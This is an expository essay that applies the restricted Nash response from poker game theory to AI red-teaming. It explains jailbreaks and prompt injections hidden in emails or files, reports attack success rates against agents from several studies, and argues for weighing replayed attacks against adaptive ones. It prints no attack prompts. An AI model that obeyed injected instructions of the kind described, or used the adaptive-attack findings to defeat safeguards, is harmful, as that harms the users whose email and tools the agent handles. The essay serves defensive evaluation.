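# Restricted Nash response as a model for adversarial red-teaming

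## Preparing a defence for known and unknown attackers

A company runs an AI assistant that reads and acts on its customers' email. Over the past year, its security team has logged several hundred attacks on the assistant, most of which used the same few tricks. The team has two weeks to strengthen the system before the next release, which is only enough time to prepare for one kind of attack. It can defend against the tricks in the log, which will probably turn up again next month, or against the cleverest attacker it can imagine, who would study the new defence and exploit whatever it leaves open.

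A poker player who has watched an opponent for thousands of hands can play to exploit that opponent's habits, or can play a cautious strategy that holds up against anyone. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response (RNR). This is a strategy computed against an opponent who follows a known pattern with probability p and is otherwise free to do the most damage it can. People who defend AI systems also face a mixture of familiar and unknown attackers, so the method seems like it should carry over. Judging whether it does requires a little game theory and some knowledge of how people test AI systems by attacking them.

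### What a red team does

A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner or an independent evaluator to find its failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* describes a typical exercise, in which testers may be told what the model is not supposed to do and then try one prompt after another to make it do that.

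Much of this work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to persuade the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. The company with the email assistant has to worry mostly about prompt injection.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and outside evaluators tested some versions of the model. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for adversarial testing. Government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also run red-teaming exercises. Members of the public sometimes take part as well. In *How Vulnerable Are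 AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attacker can also be a program. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used two language models, one after the other, to write attacks on three Anthropic models, with no human expert involved.

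The basic product of red-teaming is a collection of failures, which is enough for some purposes. A single example proves that a failure is possible, and the failure may be one nobody had thought of. But evaluators increasingly want a number too, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. In the public competition, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

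This number is less simple than it looks, because a great deal hangs on what counts as an attempt. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 5 on coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.31% of the tries succeeded. Yet in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%, at least one try got through. Both figures are correct, and an attacker who can afford to keep trying will care about the second. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, then the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

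1 − (1 − s)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and the attacker makes 392 attempts (k), the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out this example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts per goal and the other had one.

Real systems do not follow the formula exactly. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If the chance of success had been 57% on every try in every case, the average after 25 tries would have been almost 100%. So the attacks must have failed almost every time in some cases and succeeded almost at once in others.

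Franco used a panel of five language models to judge whether each attack worked, and counted a success only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes flagged by the attacking program's own scorer in one campaign and 93.8% in another. Without the panel, the first campaign's success rate would have been more than six times as high.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which has no definite value until the evaluator specifies what the attackers want, what they know and can do, and what counts as success. If the attackers change, the true value can change even when the system stays the same. The email company's success rate for last year's attacks is therefore a different quantity from its success rate for someone who has studied the new defence, and good evidence about the first may be poor evidence about the second.

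### Replayed and adaptive attacks

A replayed attack is a test attack that the evaluator copies or samples from recorded attacks. Replaying takes little effort, and every system can face the same test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for prompt injection. Its "static" attacker writes the malicious text before the AI system starts work and never queries the system. Its adaptive attacker plants a text, watches what the system does with it, and revises the text.

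Attacks developed against a specific model can succeed far more often than replayed ones. CAISI ran both kinds of test on an agent (a model that can act through software tools) built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then organised a red-teaming exercise against this model, developing new attacks on some tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed between the tests, so a report based only on the replayed attacks would have greatly understated its vulnerability.

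That model is now two years old, but later work supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues tested a small open model, undefended and with each of seven defences, and took the highest success rate for each set-up. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Some of that rise probably comes from the choice of cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones, which needed far more resources, on 40 cases picked for their vulnerability. Franco found a wider relative gap on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, while the strongest adaptive search succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0% respectively. However, a whole search counts as one attempt, so the adaptive figures reflect persistence as well as adaptation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025),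 the best-known statement of the general case, reports attacks that got past 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero.

Replayed attacks are still useful, because attackers copy one another and an attack that works on one model can work on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the public competition were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse did not hold. A defender who ignores recorded attacks is vulnerable even to unskilled people who copy them.

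An adaptive test also does not show what will happen after release, because it can overstate the danger from ordinary attackers and understate the danger from the best one. Anthropic calls the attacker in its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since it optimises directly against the test scenarios and has many attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and every failed attempt raises the chance that someone notices. The competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study could read the conversation they were about to corrupt and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, but that seems too strong, because a more skilful attacker than any of the 464 competitors might have done better.

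In practice, an attack can fall between the two kinds. Anthropic's automated attacker for the coding tests had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it on Sonnet 5. For Sonnet 5, this is closer to a very good replay than to an attack tailored to it. The attacker succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models it had trained against, and in 0.31% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, and they do not show how much of the difference comes from Sonnet 5 being more robust and how much from the attacker not having trained against it.

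### The same choice in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out the choice exactly. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. One player wins whatever the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, and under a mixed strategy the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

One mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who plays rock, this strategy wins a third of the rounds (with paper), loses a third (with scissors) and draws the rest, for an average of 0. The average is also 0 against paper, scissors or any mixture of moves. No other strategy guarantees a better result, so uniform play is the equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one with the best guaranteed expected result against any opponent, and that result is the value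 of the game, here 0.

So nobody can beat uniform play on average, but it also wins nothing from a bad opponent. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) describes a programming tournament in which 24 programs tried to model their opponents and one chose its moves at random. The random player came 20th out of 25, behind programs that had won their points from predictable opponents.

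Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response, the strategy that does best against this particular opponent, is to play paper every time. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per round. A strategy's gain is the amount it earns from a known opponent above the value of the game, so always playing paper has a gain of 0.25 and uniform play has a gain of 0.

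The trouble comes if the opponent switches to scissors, because always playing paper then loses every round. Exploitability measures this danger. It is how far below the value of the game a strategy falls against the opponent that hurts it most. In symbols, following Johanson and colleagues,

exploitability of σ₁ = v₁ − min u₁(σ₁, σ₂),

where v₁ is the value of the game to the first player, u₁ is that player's expected result, and the minimum runs over every strategy σ₂ the opponent could use. For constant paper this gives 0 − (−1) = 1, and for uniform play it gives 0. A strategy is ε-safe, a notion McCracken and Bowling introduced, if its exploitability is at most ε.

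There is also a middle way. Play rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time, and scissors never.

| Strategy | Average result against the opponent who overplays rock | Average result against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 (about 0.17) | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | −1 | 1 |

The middle strategy has two thirds of the best response's gain and one third of its exploitability. No 1/3-safe strategy gains more against this opponent. For example, a player who uses constant paper in a random third of the rounds and uniform play in the rest has the same exploitability of 1/3 but a gain of only 1/12. The middle strategy does better because it drops scissors, the worst move against an opponent who plays so much rock, and it keeps rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. Returns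 diminish beyond this point, since moving from the middle strategy to constant paper adds 2/3 to the exploitability and only 1/12 to the gain.

McCracken and Bowling found some practical support for limiting exploitability in this way. They gave each of the 24 modelling programs a rule that capped its expected loss per round, raising the cap after good results and lowering it after bad ones. With the rule, fifteen programs scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse. The weaker modellers benefited most, which makes sense because a bad model does more harm when the player trusts it completely.

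### From the small game to the large one

For the security team in the opening example, preparing only for the attacks in its log would be like always playing paper, and preparing only for the worst attacker would be like playing each move with equal probability. In games much larger than rock-paper-scissors, can one strategy get most of the gain against a known opponent while remaining hard to exploit? If so, does the same hold for red-teaming?

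Computing an RNR is one way to find such strategies, with p as the weight on the model of the opponent. At p = 0 the RNR is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. When p is above 0, an RNR is generally exploitable to a limited degree, so an opponent who works out the strategy can win from it, up to that limit. A poker player may accept a small expected loss in return for a larger expected profit. For a system that can send money or delete files, the loss depends on how much damage a single successful attack does, which an attack success rate does not measure.

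Poker also has the advantage that its rules define every move an opponent can make, so one can at least try to compute the worst case. Nobody has a complete list of possible attacks on an AI system. CAISI's red-teamers found their 81% attack by looking for one that was not yet on record.

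## Theory: how a restricted Nash response is defined and what is proved about it

McCracken and Bowling, who introduced the cap on exploitability, also proposed a rule for choosing a strategy under it. The defender first decides how much to risk in case the model of the opponent is wrong. Among all the strategies that stay within that limit, the defender then picks the one that earns the most against the model. The result is an ε-safe best response. If σ_fix is the strategy that represents the known population, and ex(σ₁) is the exploitability of the defender's strategy σ₁, then an ε-safe best response solves the problem

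maximise u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) over all σ₁ with ex(σ₁) ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, only equilibrium strategies qualify. When ε is at least the largest loss the game allows, every strategy qualifies, so the result is an ordinary best response.

The same rock-paper-scissors opponent as before, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, illustrates the values in between. Against this opponent, rock averages 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4, so a defender who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c gains (b − c)/4 on average. If the opponent switches to a constant move, the defender averages b − c against rock, c − a against paper and a − b against scissors. Capping exploitability at ε means none of these three averages may fall below −ε.

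When ε is small, the defender gains most by moving probability from scissors to paper and leaving rock at 1/3, which gives a gain of ε/2. At ε = 1/3, the probability of scissors reaches zero. Any further increase in paper must come from rock, which does better than scissors against this opponent. The gain is then (1 + ε)/8, so each extra unit of exploitability adds only an eighth of a unit of gain, down from half a unit.

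*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses a simpler compromise as a baseline. Before each game, a biased coin toss decides whether to play the best response or an equilibrium strategy. The earlier mix of always playing paper and playing uniformly at random was an example.

| Exploitability allowed (ε) | ε-safe best response (rock, paper, scissors) | Its gain | Gain of the coin-toss mix |
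|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33, 0.53, 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 1/6, 5/6, 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

To gain 1/6, the coin-toss mix has to accept an exploitability of 2/3, twice what the ε-safe best response needs.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a version of this compromise for statistics half a century earlier, in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They considered a person who must choose a statistical procedure and has a rough idea, from past experience, of how likely each state of the world is. Wald's minimax theory recommends the procedure with the smallest maximum risk, where risk is the expected loss in a given state. Someone who trusted the rough idea completely would instead minimise the average risk under it. Hodges and Lehmann proposed minimising that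 average only among procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a fixed amount, and called the results restricted Bayes solutions. If σ_fix replaces the guessed distribution and the worst opponent replaces the worst state, this is the ε-safe best response. The main difference is that no adversary chooses the state of the world in the statistical problem. Johanson and colleagues, who came to the problem through McCracken and Bowling, do not cite the 1952 paper.

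The rule is simple but hard to apply to a large game. In rock-paper-scissors, the cap amounts to three inequalities. Johanson and colleagues studied heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. The cap also applies to the strategy as a whole, so whether a risky bet in one situation keeps the defender within it depends on what the defender does in all the others. Johanson and colleagues judged the 2004 method infeasible even for games of moderate size, and nobody had used it outside rock-paper-scissors. Meanwhile, programs for finding equilibria were improving quickly, and by 2007 they could handle simplified poker games with 10¹⁰ states. Johanson and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the game so that an ordinary equilibrium strategy of the changed game would be the compromise they wanted.

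### The restricted game

The modified game starts with a coin toss. With probability p, the opponent must play σ_fix for the whole game, and with probability 1 − p, the opponent can play any strategy. The opponent sees the result of the toss, but the defender does not. We call the unrestricted opponent the free attacker, even in card games.

Johanson and colleagues motivate this with the example of a poker program that has just been updated. The defender has a good model of the old version and expects the new one to play 75% of hands the same way. The new version could play the other 25% in any way, so the defender assumes the worst about them and sets p to 0.75.

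Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, draw the restricted game as two copies of the original, joined at the top by the coin toss. In one copy the opponent's moves follow σ_fix, and in the other the opponent chooses them. The defender cannot tell the copies apart and so must use the same strategy in both. Each of the defender's information sets (sets of positions the defender cannot distinguish) therefore covers matching positions in the two copies.

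The defender can still learn something about the coin from the opponent's moves. Suppose p is 0.75, and on the first move the model raises one time in ten while the free attacker always raises. After a raise, the probability that the opponent is following the model drops from 75% to 0.075/(0.075 + 0.25), or about 23%. A good strategy in the restricted game is therefore more cautious after moves the model rarely makes.

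For the formal definition, let Σ₂ be the set of all the opponent's strategies. Write mix_p(σ_fix, σ₂′) for the strategy that follows σ_fix with probability p and σ₂′ otherwise, with one coin toss before the game starts. The opponent in the restricted game can use any strategy in the set

Σ₂(p, σ_fix) = { mix_p(σ_fix, σ₂′) : σ₂′ in Σ₂ }.

A pair of strategies (σ₁, σ₂) is a restricted Nash equilibrium if σ₂ does at least as well against σ₁ as any other strategy in Σ₂(p, σ_fix), and σ₁ is a best response to σ₂. In that case σ₁ is a p-restricted Nash response to σ_fix. Since the coin falls only once per game, the defender's expected result is a plain average of the two cases:

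u₁(σ₁, mix_p(σ_fix, σ₂′)) = p u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) + (1 − p) u₁(σ₁, σ₂′).

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) points out that a restricted Nash response differs from a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium opponent, because the free attacker knows that the defender is trying to exploit the model and adjusts. In rock-paper-scissors, a blend of the rock-heavy opponent and a uniform one still plays too much rock, however small the rock-heavy opponent's share, so the best response is constant paper, which has the maximum exploitability of 1. In the restricted game, the free attacker would answer constant paper with constant scissors, and this threat keeps the defender's strategy moderate.

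### The theorem and its proof

Johanson and colleagues connect the restricted game to McCracken and Bowling's rule in their Theorem 1. They prove that for any p above 0, every RNR to σ_fix is an ε-safe best response to σ_fix for some ε, which can be the RNR's own exploitability. So no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the RNR does.

To prove it, let σ₁ be the RNR, let τ be the free attacker's strategy in the same restricted equilibrium, and let ε = ex(σ₁). Assume for now that p < 1.

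The free attacker's choice affects only the second term of the average above. Since the game is zero-sum, the best choice for the attacker is the worst one for the defender. The defender's result against τ is therefore v₁ − ε, by the definition of exploitability, and the defender's result in the restricted game is

p u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) + (1 − p)(v₁ − ε).

Now let ρ be any other strategy with an exploitability of at most ε, and suppose the defender uses it against the same restricted opponent. The result cannot be better than before, because σ₁ is a best response to that opponent. And against τ, as against anyone else, ρ earns at least v₁ − ε. So

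p u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) + (1 − p)(v₁ − ε)
≥ p u₁(ρ, σ_fix) + (1 − p) u₁(ρ, τ)
≥ p u₁(ρ, σ_fix) + (1 − p)(v₁ − ε).

The top and bottom lines both contain (1 − p)(v₁ − ε). Subtracting it and dividing by p leaves

u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) ≥ u₁(ρ, σ_fix),

which is what the theorem claims. If p = 1, the RNR is a best response to σ_fix, so no strategy of any kind earns more against the model.

The proof divides by p, so it does not cover p = 0, and the theorem can fail there. At p = 0 the restricted game is the original game, and σ_fix has no influence on it. If the game has several equilibrium strategies, a solver might return one that earns less against σ_fix than another would. This cannot happen for any p above 0.

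### The price of exploitability

The same calculation gives a more useful description of what an RNR does. In symbols, a strategy's gain is u₁(σ₁, σ_fix) − v₁. If the free attacker always picks the most damaging reply, any strategy σ₁ has an expected result in the restricted game of

v₁ + p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability.

The restricted game is itself a two-player zero-sum game, so the defender's equilibrium strategies are the ones with the best guaranteed result. As v₁ is a constant, an RNR is a strategy that maximises

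p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability.

The defender will therefore accept up to p/(1 − p) units of exploitability for one more unit of gain. That limit is one unit at p = 0.5, nine at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. A p of 0.9 thus gives little weight to risk, though it may sound careful because it allows for the model being wrong one time in ten.

Raising p can never lower the exploitability of the RNR. A higher p gives exploitability less weight in the defender's objective. If the defender switched to a less exploitable strategy when p rose, that strategy would have been an even better choice at the old p, where exploitability had more weight, so the defender would already have been using it. The gain against the model cannot fall either, because the defender would have no reason to accept a lower gain with the same or higher exploitability.

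A limit on exploitability also follows. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and cannot have a negative gain, so it scores at least 0 on the weighted sum. The RNR must score at least as well, which means that p × gain is at least (1 − p) × exploitability, or

exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p).

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, prove this bound, with added error terms, for a method that looks only a few moves ahead. They note that it also holds for an ordinary RNR, although they know of no explicit statement of it in the 2007 paper. At p = 0.5, for instance, an RNR's exploitability can be no greater than its gain against the model. The bound can be very loose. In their tests on a small poker game, exploitability at p = 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

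The bound gives a crude way to choose p in advance. Let G be the gain of the best response, the most that any strategy can gain from the model. Then setting p to ε/(ε + G) or less guarantees an exploitability of at most ε. In the rock-paper-scissors example G is 1/4, so a defender who wants to keep exploitability to at most 0.1 could use any p up to about 0.29. The guarantee is of little use here, because at p = 0.29 the RNR is uniform play and gains nothing.

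### Thresholds in rock-paper-scissors

For any single strategy, the weighted sum is a straight line in p. It starts at minus the strategy's exploitability when p = 0 and ends at its gain when p = 1. Three of these lines matter here:

- uniform play: 0
- rock 1/3, paper 2/3: p/2 − 1/3
- constant paper: 5p/4 − 1

The RNR is whichever strategy has the highest line at the chosen p. The first two lines cross at p = 2/3 and the last two at p = 8/9.

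| Range of p | RNR | Gain | Exploitability | What the free attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | Plays less rock than the model, to even out the overall mix |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | Plays only paper and scissors |
| 8/9 to 1 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 | Always plays scissors |

At p = 0.5 the defender gains nothing, even though the opponent has to play too much rock in half of all games, because the free attacker can make up for it in the other half. Following the model produces rock in a quarter of all games, and paper and scissors in an eighth each. If the free attacker plays rock a sixth of the time and the other two moves five twelfths of the time each, the combined opponent plays every move a third of the time. The defender cannot see the coin, so it has nothing to exploit.

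This stops working at p = 2/3, where the model alone supplies rock in a third of all rounds. Above that, the combined opponent plays too much rock whatever the free attacker does. At p = 0.75 the free attacker plays paper 5/12 of the time and scissors 7/12. Rock and paper then each earn the defender 1/24 per round, and scissors loses 1/12. The weighted sum also gives 1/24 for the defender's strategy, since 0.75 × 1/6 − 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/24.

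The table has no exploitabilities between 0 and 1/3, although the ε-safe best response for ε = 0.2 exists and gains 0.10. RNRs with these exploitabilities occur only at the threshold p = 2/3. There, the weight on exploitability relative to gain, (1 − p)/p, is 1/2, and each unit of added exploitability in this range also raises the gain by 1/2. The defender is therefore indifferent between uniform play, the strategy with rock 1/3 and paper 2/3, and every mixture of the two. All of them are RNRs, and a solver could return any of them. At a slightly lower p the RNR has exploitability 0, and at a slightly higher p it has exploitability 1/3. The same happens at p = 8/9, where the relative weight is 1/8, for exploitabilities between 1/3 and 1.

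Every game with finitely many moves and positions works this way, because the curve of best gain against exploitability is made of straight pieces. The curve usually has more pieces in larger games. In a pair of small games that Milec and colleagues built for a 2021 paper, five different actions become the best choice in turn as p rises. Johanson and colleagues write that one can vary p to obtain the best response for a chosen level of safety, but this is true only if one handles the thresholds with some care.

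A defender who wants an exploitability of 0.2 can mix the strategies on either side of the threshold. Playing rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 in a random 60% of rounds, and uniformly in the rest, gives a gain of 0.10, the highest possible at that exploitability. This works because both strategies are RNRs at the same p. Uniform play and constant paper are never RNRs at the same p, so a mixture of them is more exploitable than it needs to be for its gain.

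The waste can be very large in bigger games. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared the two approaches in Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker used in research, with the same model and p = 0.5 for both. Tossing a coin between a best response and an equilibrium strategy led to exploitabilities of up to 2.04 chips per hand, while solving a restricted game kept exploitability to about 0.15. Their restricted game applies p at every decision instead of once per hand, so it is closely related to the RNR but not identical.

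### Solving the restricted game

A small restricted game is a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. For rock-paper-scissors, let t stand for the defender's result against the worst opponent. The program is

maximise p(b − c)/4 + (1 − p)t
subject to t ≤ b − c, t ≤ c − a, t ≤ a − b,
a + b + c = 1, and a, b, c ≥ 0.

The three upper limits on t are the results against constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors. Solvers handle these instantly, but in poker the same approach would need one constraint for every complete plan the opponent could follow, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. The sequence form avoids this problem because its variables are the probabilities with which a player makes each sequence of moves, such as a raise followed by a call, and there are far fewer sequences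 than complete plans. In this form, the restriction sets a lower bound on the probability of each of the opponent's sequences. If the model plays a sequence with probability 0.4 and p is 0.75, the opponent must play it with probability at least 0.3. Johanson and colleagues note that an RNR only requires adding these lower bounds to the standard program.

The poker experiments used regret minimisation instead. A program plays the restricted game against itself many times. After each round it calculates the regret for every move in every situation, which is how much better that move would have done than the current strategy. In the next round it chooses moves in proportion to their accumulated regret and ignores moves whose total is negative. The strategy can change a lot from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average approaches an equilibrium strategy.

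In rock-paper-scissors at p = 0.75, suppose both sides start by playing uniformly. The model plays too much rock, so paper is the only move with positive regret, and the defender switches to constant paper. The free attacker then switches to scissors, the best response. The defender's regret for not playing rock becomes positive, so it plays some rock again. The strategies keep swinging, but the defender's average play settles at 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper.

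The restriction changes only the game, so any equilibrium solver can compute an RNR. Ponsen and colleagues used one that samples parts of the game tree instead of searching all of it. The solver can store one copy of the tree instead of two by combining the probabilities with which the model and the free attacker reach each ending.

Solvers return approximate answers, which weakens the theorem a little. If the computed strategy falls short of the best guaranteed result in the restricted game by δ, its gain can be up to δ/p below the best gain at the same exploitability, because the weighted sum multiplies gain by p. The same solver error therefore matters more when p is small.

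A larger qualification is that the game being solved is usually an approximation. Johanson and colleagues could not solve full Texas hold'em, so they treated similar hands as identical. This cut the game to about 6.45 × 10⁹ states, and computing each RNR then took less than a day on an ordinary processor of the time. The theorem holds exactly in the simplified game, but they acknowledge that the strategy's gain and exploitability may be different in the full game.

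Another way to handle large games is to look only a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, as chess programs do. In games with hidden information, this can make the estimate of exploitability inaccurate. Milec and colleagues (2021) give an example in which a risky move has a true worst-case result of −3, but one standard look-ahead technique gives −3.5 and another gives −2. The defender passes up gains if the estimate is too pessimistic and is more exposed than intended if it is too optimistic. They address this by keeping all the previously solved parts of the game in the calculation, which works for short games such as poker but takes too much computation for long ones.

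### How large ε can be

The theorem puts no limit on ε. Always playing paper is an RNR for every p above 8/9, and it is an ε-safe best response with ε = 1, the largest value possible in rock-paper-scissors. An RNR does as well against the fixed opponent strategy as its level of exploitability allows, but that level may be more than the defender can accept.

Choosing p by experience does not solve this, because the exploitability that results from a given p depends on the model. In one set of Li and Huang's tests, the target was an exploitability of at most 0.15 chips per hand. A fixed p of 0.5 stayed just below it, at 0.143, while a fixed p of 0.7 reached 0.248. Their program computes the worst-case loss of each finished strategy before using it, and rejects any strategy that exceeds the target. In Leduc hold'em this check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for computing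 the strategy. The check is valid regardless of the opponent model, but it requires a game small enough for a computer to search completely for the worst reply.

Exploitability is also an average, so the bound limits only the expected loss. A defender with an exploitability of 0.15 chips per hand can lose far more than that on a single hand.

### What happens if the model is wrong

The theorem compares strategies by their expected result against σ_fix. If the real opponent plays differently, the RNR may gain less or even lose, and in general the only remaining guarantee is that its expected result will not fall below v₁ − ε. Suppose the defender has prepared for an opponent who plays rock half the time, but the real one plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 then loses 1/12 per round on average, while always playing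 paper loses 1/4 and uniform play breaks even.

Some errors in the defender's model of the opponent matter less than others. Against an opponent who plays rock with probability r, playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 earns r − 1/3 per round, however the opponent divides the remaining moves between paper and scissors. The defender therefore profits whenever the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time, even if the rest of the model is wrong. Constant paper earns r minus the probability of scissors. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and scissors 60%, it loses 0.2 per round, while the more cautious strategy wins about 0.07.

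Johanson and Bowling found that when the opponent model was built from too few observations, raising p could make an RNR earn less against the real opponent and also become more exploitable.

There is one kind of error for which the weighted sum gives an exact answer. Suppose the opponent follows the model in a share s of all games and does something unknown in the rest. The best guarantee that any strategy can offer on average is then

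v₁ + s × gain − (1 − s) × exploitability.

The RNR maximises this quantity when p = s. For any RNR, p × gain is at least (1 − p) × exploitability, so the defender's expected payoff is at least the value of the game whenever s is at least p. If the rock-heavy model is right in 70% of rounds, playing rock 1/3 and paper 2/3 guarantees an average of about 0.017 per round. At that same 70%, always playing paper, which is the right choice for a defender who believes the model is right in 90% of rounds, could lose an average of as much as 0.125 per round.

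## Theory: red-teaming written as the same game

In a red-teaming version of the restricted game, the email company from the opening example is the natural defender. It chooses the safeguards and how its testers spend their two weeks, and the game restricts neither choice. The attackers are the partly known side, like the updated poker program in the example from Johanson and colleagues, because last year's log is a good guide to most of them but not all.

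### Who plays which part

During a test, a red team takes the attackers' place. To play the restricted opponent, it replays attacks from the log with probability p and otherwise searches for the attacks that work best against the system being tested.

The restricted game gives the test two rules. First, the free attacker responds to the actual defence, so the red team's free search has to run after the company has stopped changing the system. Second, the defender cannot see the coin, so details such as the name of the sending account should not reveal whether a test attack is a replay, though the system may still recognise an old trick from its wording.

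Red teams also find failures for the company to fix. In the game, that work is part of the defender's move, because it changes the defence. The same people can do both jobs, but once the company has used an attack to improve the system, blocking that attack in a later test is poor evidence that the system will block new attacks.

The evaluator measures two breach rates (attack success rates). One comes from the replayed attacks and the other from the most successful free attack. Turning them into a gain and an exploitability would require the value of the game, which nobody knows for a real AI system. But this value is the same for every defence, so to compare two of them the evaluator only needs to work out

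p × breach rate under replay + (1 − p) × breach rate under the worst attack

for each defence, and prefer the one with the lower total.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report rates of both kinds for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. When they replayed recorded attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, none succeeded. GPT-Red, an attacking program that can query the model and revise its attacks, succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts in the same setting. With p = 0.8, these figures give a total below 0.8%. The worst case is higher than 4%, because GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on several sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training.

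Banks already undergo tests with a similar structure. Under European Union rules on testing financial firms' cyber defences, a firm selects at least three attack scenarios. All but one must follow intelligence about real attackers, and the remaining one may use a "potentially fictive" threat that the firm might face in future. The European Central Bank (ECB) calls this scenario-X in TIBER-EU, its 2025 framework for such tests. Under TIBER-EU, testers may also convert one of the ordinary scenarios into a scenario-X partway through if the firm and the supervising authority agree.

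If the three scenarios carry equal weight, these rules amount to a p of at least 2/3. The match is loose, because testers who imitate a known group use its methods but still adapt them to the target. The rules also set a maximum for the free part but no minimum, so a firm can leave it out, which corresponds to p = 1. A company worried about exploitability would probably want a minimum instead.

### The reverse assignment

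One could also swap the roles, making the red team the unrestricted player and the developer the partly known opponent. The red team knows from earlier tests where systems of this kind tend to be weak, and it wants to find as many failures as it can in a limited number of attempts. With probability p the developer's system has the usual weaknesses, and otherwise the developer has tuned it to the test.

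Suppose a developer has time to fix one of two weaknesses before an audit, and the auditor has time to test one. In 80% of past audits, developers left the first weakness open. An auditor who always tests the first weakness will find a failure 80% of the time, until developers notice, always fix that weakness and pass every audit. An auditor who tests each weakness half the time finds a failure in 50% of audits whatever the developers do. The auditor's RNR is to test each weakness half the time when p is below 5/8, and to always test the first when p is above it.

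Some real red-teaming fits this description. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attacking team's entry in a tournament that limited how many interactions each team could have with the defending systems. The team treated its attack strategies like slot machines with unknown payouts. One of its methods, Thompson sampling, starts with a uniform probability distribution over each strategy's success rate and updates it after every attempt. It then draws a success rate from each strategy's distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. It therefore increasingly favors strategies that have worked against a given defender, but still tries the others occasionally.

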